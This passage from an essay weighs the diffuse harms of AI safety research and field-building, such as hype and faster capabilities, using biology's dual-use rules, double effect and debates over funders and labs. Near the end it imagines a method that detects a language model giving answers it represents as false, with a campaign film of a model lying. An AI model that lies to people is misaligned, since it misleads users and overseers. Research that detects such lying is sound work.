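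Judging the launch separately works best when someone made a distinct decision to seek attention or money. It works less well for a safety team inside a company that has already set a release date, since the team knows what its work will make possible. Motives are also hard to establish. Christiano wasn't sure that OpenAI had set out to create hype, but he thought it likely enough to show that the company hadn't worried much about avoiding it. A reviewer could more easily check whether the company foresaw the attention and what it did to limit it.

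### How biologists deal with foreseeable misuse

Life scientists have argued for decades about research that could help cure a disease or spread one. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* argues that a scientist who reasonably appears to face this problem can't ignore it. She can work out the likely uses of her results and then decide whether to go ahead, or she can try to escape the problem, perhaps by developing a way to prevent the misuse. The paper notes that many scientists have historically done neither, and have denied any duty to consider the question.

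An AI safety researcher can often avoid much of the problem by publishing work without promoting it. Guest and colleagues also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards. They warn that this makes the findings harder to check and will often be inappropriate.

Official rules in biology are much narrower than this general duty. The US government's 2012 policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. It addressed research that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge others could "directly" misapply to cause serious harm. In 2011, a US advisory board reviewed two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. It recommended publishing the general conclusions but withholding the details needed to repeat the work, although it later supported publishing revised versions in full.

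The board was therefore more worried about revealing a method than about drawing attention to an idea. Rules like these wouldn't have covered the American warnings that seem to have drawn al-Qaeda to biological weapons. They are a precedent for leaving diffuse effects out of a formal review, since a committee can examine a method much more reliably than it can predict who will become interested in an idea. But they don't show that diffuse effects are harmless.

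The doctrine of double effect, an old principle in ethics, gives a more detailed test for harms that someone foresees but doesn't intend. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make microbes more dangerous, lists its conditions:

- The act isn't wrong in itself.
- The person foresees the bad effect but doesn't intend it.
- The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect.
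- The good effect outweighs the bad one.

The standard example is a driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and kills one pedestrian. The pedestrian's death plays no part in saving the crowd.

A press campaign about AI risk can meet the third condition. The publicity causes both voters' concern and investors' excitement, and the concern doesn't depend on the excitement. A safety-minded company has more trouble meeting the condition if it plans to become rich and influential by advancing capabilities, then use its influence for safety. The good effect then comes partly through the faster progress that the company considers harmful. The founders could answer that they need capable models but don't need AI to arrive sooner, which would make the acceleration a side effect again. That answer is more believable if they try to avoid accelerating the field when they can.

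The last condition requires a comparison much like Christiano's. Someone who uses double effect to avoid estimating X must still decide whether a safety benefit outweighs AI arriving earlier.

### Holding programmes and funders responsible

A funder is more likely than a single researcher to notice diffuse effects. Bergal's field-building team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If the programmes it supports trained 1,000 people and 100 of them joined capabilities teams, those 100 would bring AI forward by about 2.7 days in total, or 40 minutes each, under the assumptions used earlier for five ordinary researchers. Nobody could detect a 40-minute change, but the funder could trace the 100 careers and stop supporting the programmes that most of those people came from.

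Funders also make similar decisions repeatedly, so they can learn from their mistakes. Guest and colleagues recommend that public-interest funders ask how much a project would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, how much it might increase that risk, and whether anything could limit the increase. Applicants should answer in detail, and outside experts should look for flaws in their answers. Guest and colleagues also suggest ways to make talk of alignment less likely to start a race. For example, researchers could sometimes avoid emphasising military uses of AI, since people who think about national security often focus on who gets a technology first.

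One trainee in a thousand who founds a frontier lab can outweigh the other 999, so a funder that averages over several years may learn little about whom to support next. Funders also tend to evaluate themselves. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off potentially sympathetic people, and give power to people who make things worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of substantial harm from the wider community. She thinks the benefits have been much larger, but calls this a personal best guess.

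If only funders are responsible, a researcher has no reason to tone down a misleading press release. Funders could solve part of this problem by making accurate publicity a condition of their grants. Bergal thinks it makes sense to judge individual interventions and the particular people they affect, so someone can be sceptical of one kind of field-building and still support another.

### Credit for the movement and blame for the labs

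The comments on Bergal's post included an argument about whether field-building has done more harm than good. One person wrote that field-building, loosely defined, had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies counted, its overall effect had "probably been strongly net negative", but the commenter wasn't sure that they should count.

Oliver Habryka thought a negative total was quite plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the costs so broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The benefits he listed were the movement's long public record of worrying about AI, its altruistic motives, and its position as one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these might outweigh the harm the three labs did by accelerating AI.

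Bergal agreed that field-building should get credit for the wider movement if it gets blame for the labs. Her intuition was that the world would be worse off without that movement, with people facing the risks "more blindly". She doubted that the acceleration had been large enough for society to lose much time. She expected any acceleration from new programmes to be much smaller than in the past, because so many people now put money into AI for other reasons.

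It is fair for them to ask that good effects count as well as harmful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that lawyers mostly assess responsibility for harm, whereas historians and moralists also assess responsibility for good outcomes. Someone judging the effects of field-building is acting as a historian and has no good reason to consider only the harm.

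But symmetry doesn't settle whether the total is positive. Suppose someone estimates that the labs' early start did 100 units of harm, give or take 80, and that the wider movement did 120 units of good, give or take 90. These numbers are invented. Considering only the labs, this person would be fairly confident that field-building was harmful. After including the movement, the best estimate is 20 units of good, but if the two errors are independent, the uncertainty is

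√(80² + 90²) ≈ 120

The true value could easily be well above or below zero. Including the benefits has made the estimate fairer but much less certain.

But the errors may not be independent. If early warnings influenced people more than anyone realises, both the harm and the good are larger than estimated. In the extreme case where the same mistake explains both errors, most of the uncertainty cancels, and the answer is 20, give or take 10. Better evidence about the early movement's influence would therefore be less useful for judging whether it did good overall than people might expect.

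Replaceability also has to apply to both the harms and the benefits of field-building. A defender might say that someone would soon have started labs like OpenAI anyway, but concern about AI risk might also have grown anyway. Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public in 2023, after seeing what language models could do, and some scientists would probably have been alarmed by such models even without an organised movement. They would have had fewer ideas and institutions to draw on, and those are the contributions of field-building that are hardest to replace.

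Even if the AI safety movement has done more good than harm overall, that wouldn't justify everything it did. The people who organised early conferences about AI risk didn't have to introduce founders to investors, and the movement's funders could have supported safety research without supporting OpenAI. The movement's successes don't excuse its harmful actions if it could have succeeded without them. But if the good and harmful parts depended on each other, perhaps because the labs made governments take the movement seriously, they have to be judged together.

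Habryka made a distinction of this kind between programmes that mostly send people to places where they will have incentives to build more powerful AI or become powerful themselves, and programmes that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He said he could predict fairly confidently which kinds of field-building would be very good and which very bad. He called this distinction only the best short version of his test, and a programme like MATS does some of both.

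### One interpretability result in three versions

Suppose a researcher finds a way to detect, from a language model's internal activity, when it is giving an answer it represents as false. In the quiet version, she posts a paper and the code. In the campaign version, she also hires a publicist, gives interviews, and releases a short film of a model lying. In the company version, she raises $50 million to train large models that use her method and sell them to businesses.

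The verdicts depend on which effects count and who is responsible for them:

| Approach | Quiet paper | Media campaign | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave diffuse effects out | Acceptable if general test scores don't rise | Same verdict as for the quiet paper | Same verdict on the method, but the company's own models would raise capabilities |
| Add everything into one sum | Acceptable for most values of X | Depends on X | Depends on X and on how much safety work the company does |
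| Judge separate acts | Acceptable | The paper is acceptable, and the publicist and researcher answer for the campaign | The paper is acceptable, and the founders answer for the company |
| Hold programmes and funders responsible | A tiny addition to the funder's total | Whoever paid for the campaign answers for it | The company's backers answer for it |

All four approaches can accept the paper released with little publicity. They disagree most about the campaign, because the publicity is irrelevant under the approach that leaves out diffuse effects but has to be justified under the other three.

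Some invented numbers show how much the single sum depends on X. Suppose the paper is worth 10 person-years of safety work. The campaign adds another 10 by persuading legislators and recruiting researchers, whereas the company adds 40 through its own safety research. The quiet paper brings AI forward by an hour, the campaign by two days, and the company by 23 days, as in the earlier example of a successful founder. The net value in person-years is then:

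| X (person-years per day) | Quiet paper | Media campaign | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 19 | 43 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | −19 |
| 30 | 9 | −40 | −640 |

The company is the best choice when X is 0.3, the campaign when X is 3, and the quiet paper when X is 30. The simple assumptions above produced all three values, so a reviewer who relied on the formula could defend almost any verdict on the campaign or the company. The verdict on the quiet paper hardly changes because X multiplies acceleration, and the paper causes very little of it.

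A reviewer who sees the paper before publication could check whether the method improves general test scores, and ask specialists whether it suggests a better design for future models. She could also find out whether another team is about to publish the same result, which would make the paper's effects smaller. But she couldn't learn from these checks how investors will react or who will read the paper in five years.

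She could judge the campaign by reading the press release and watching the film. If the model lies only when researchers instruct it to, a headline about AI systems that have learned to deceive people is misleading, and correcting it would not reduce safety. She could also check whether the campaign is aimed at legislators or technology investors, and whether it calls for any action on the danger.

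A reviewer could learn even more from the company's plans, including who its investors are, whether it intends to train frontier models or only to test other companies' models, and whether its founders have made any binding promise about this. She couldn't know whether it will succeed, or whether a company that starts by selling safety tools will later build the models itself. But a journal reviewer usually won't see these plans, so the company's donors and early employees are much better placed to ask about them.
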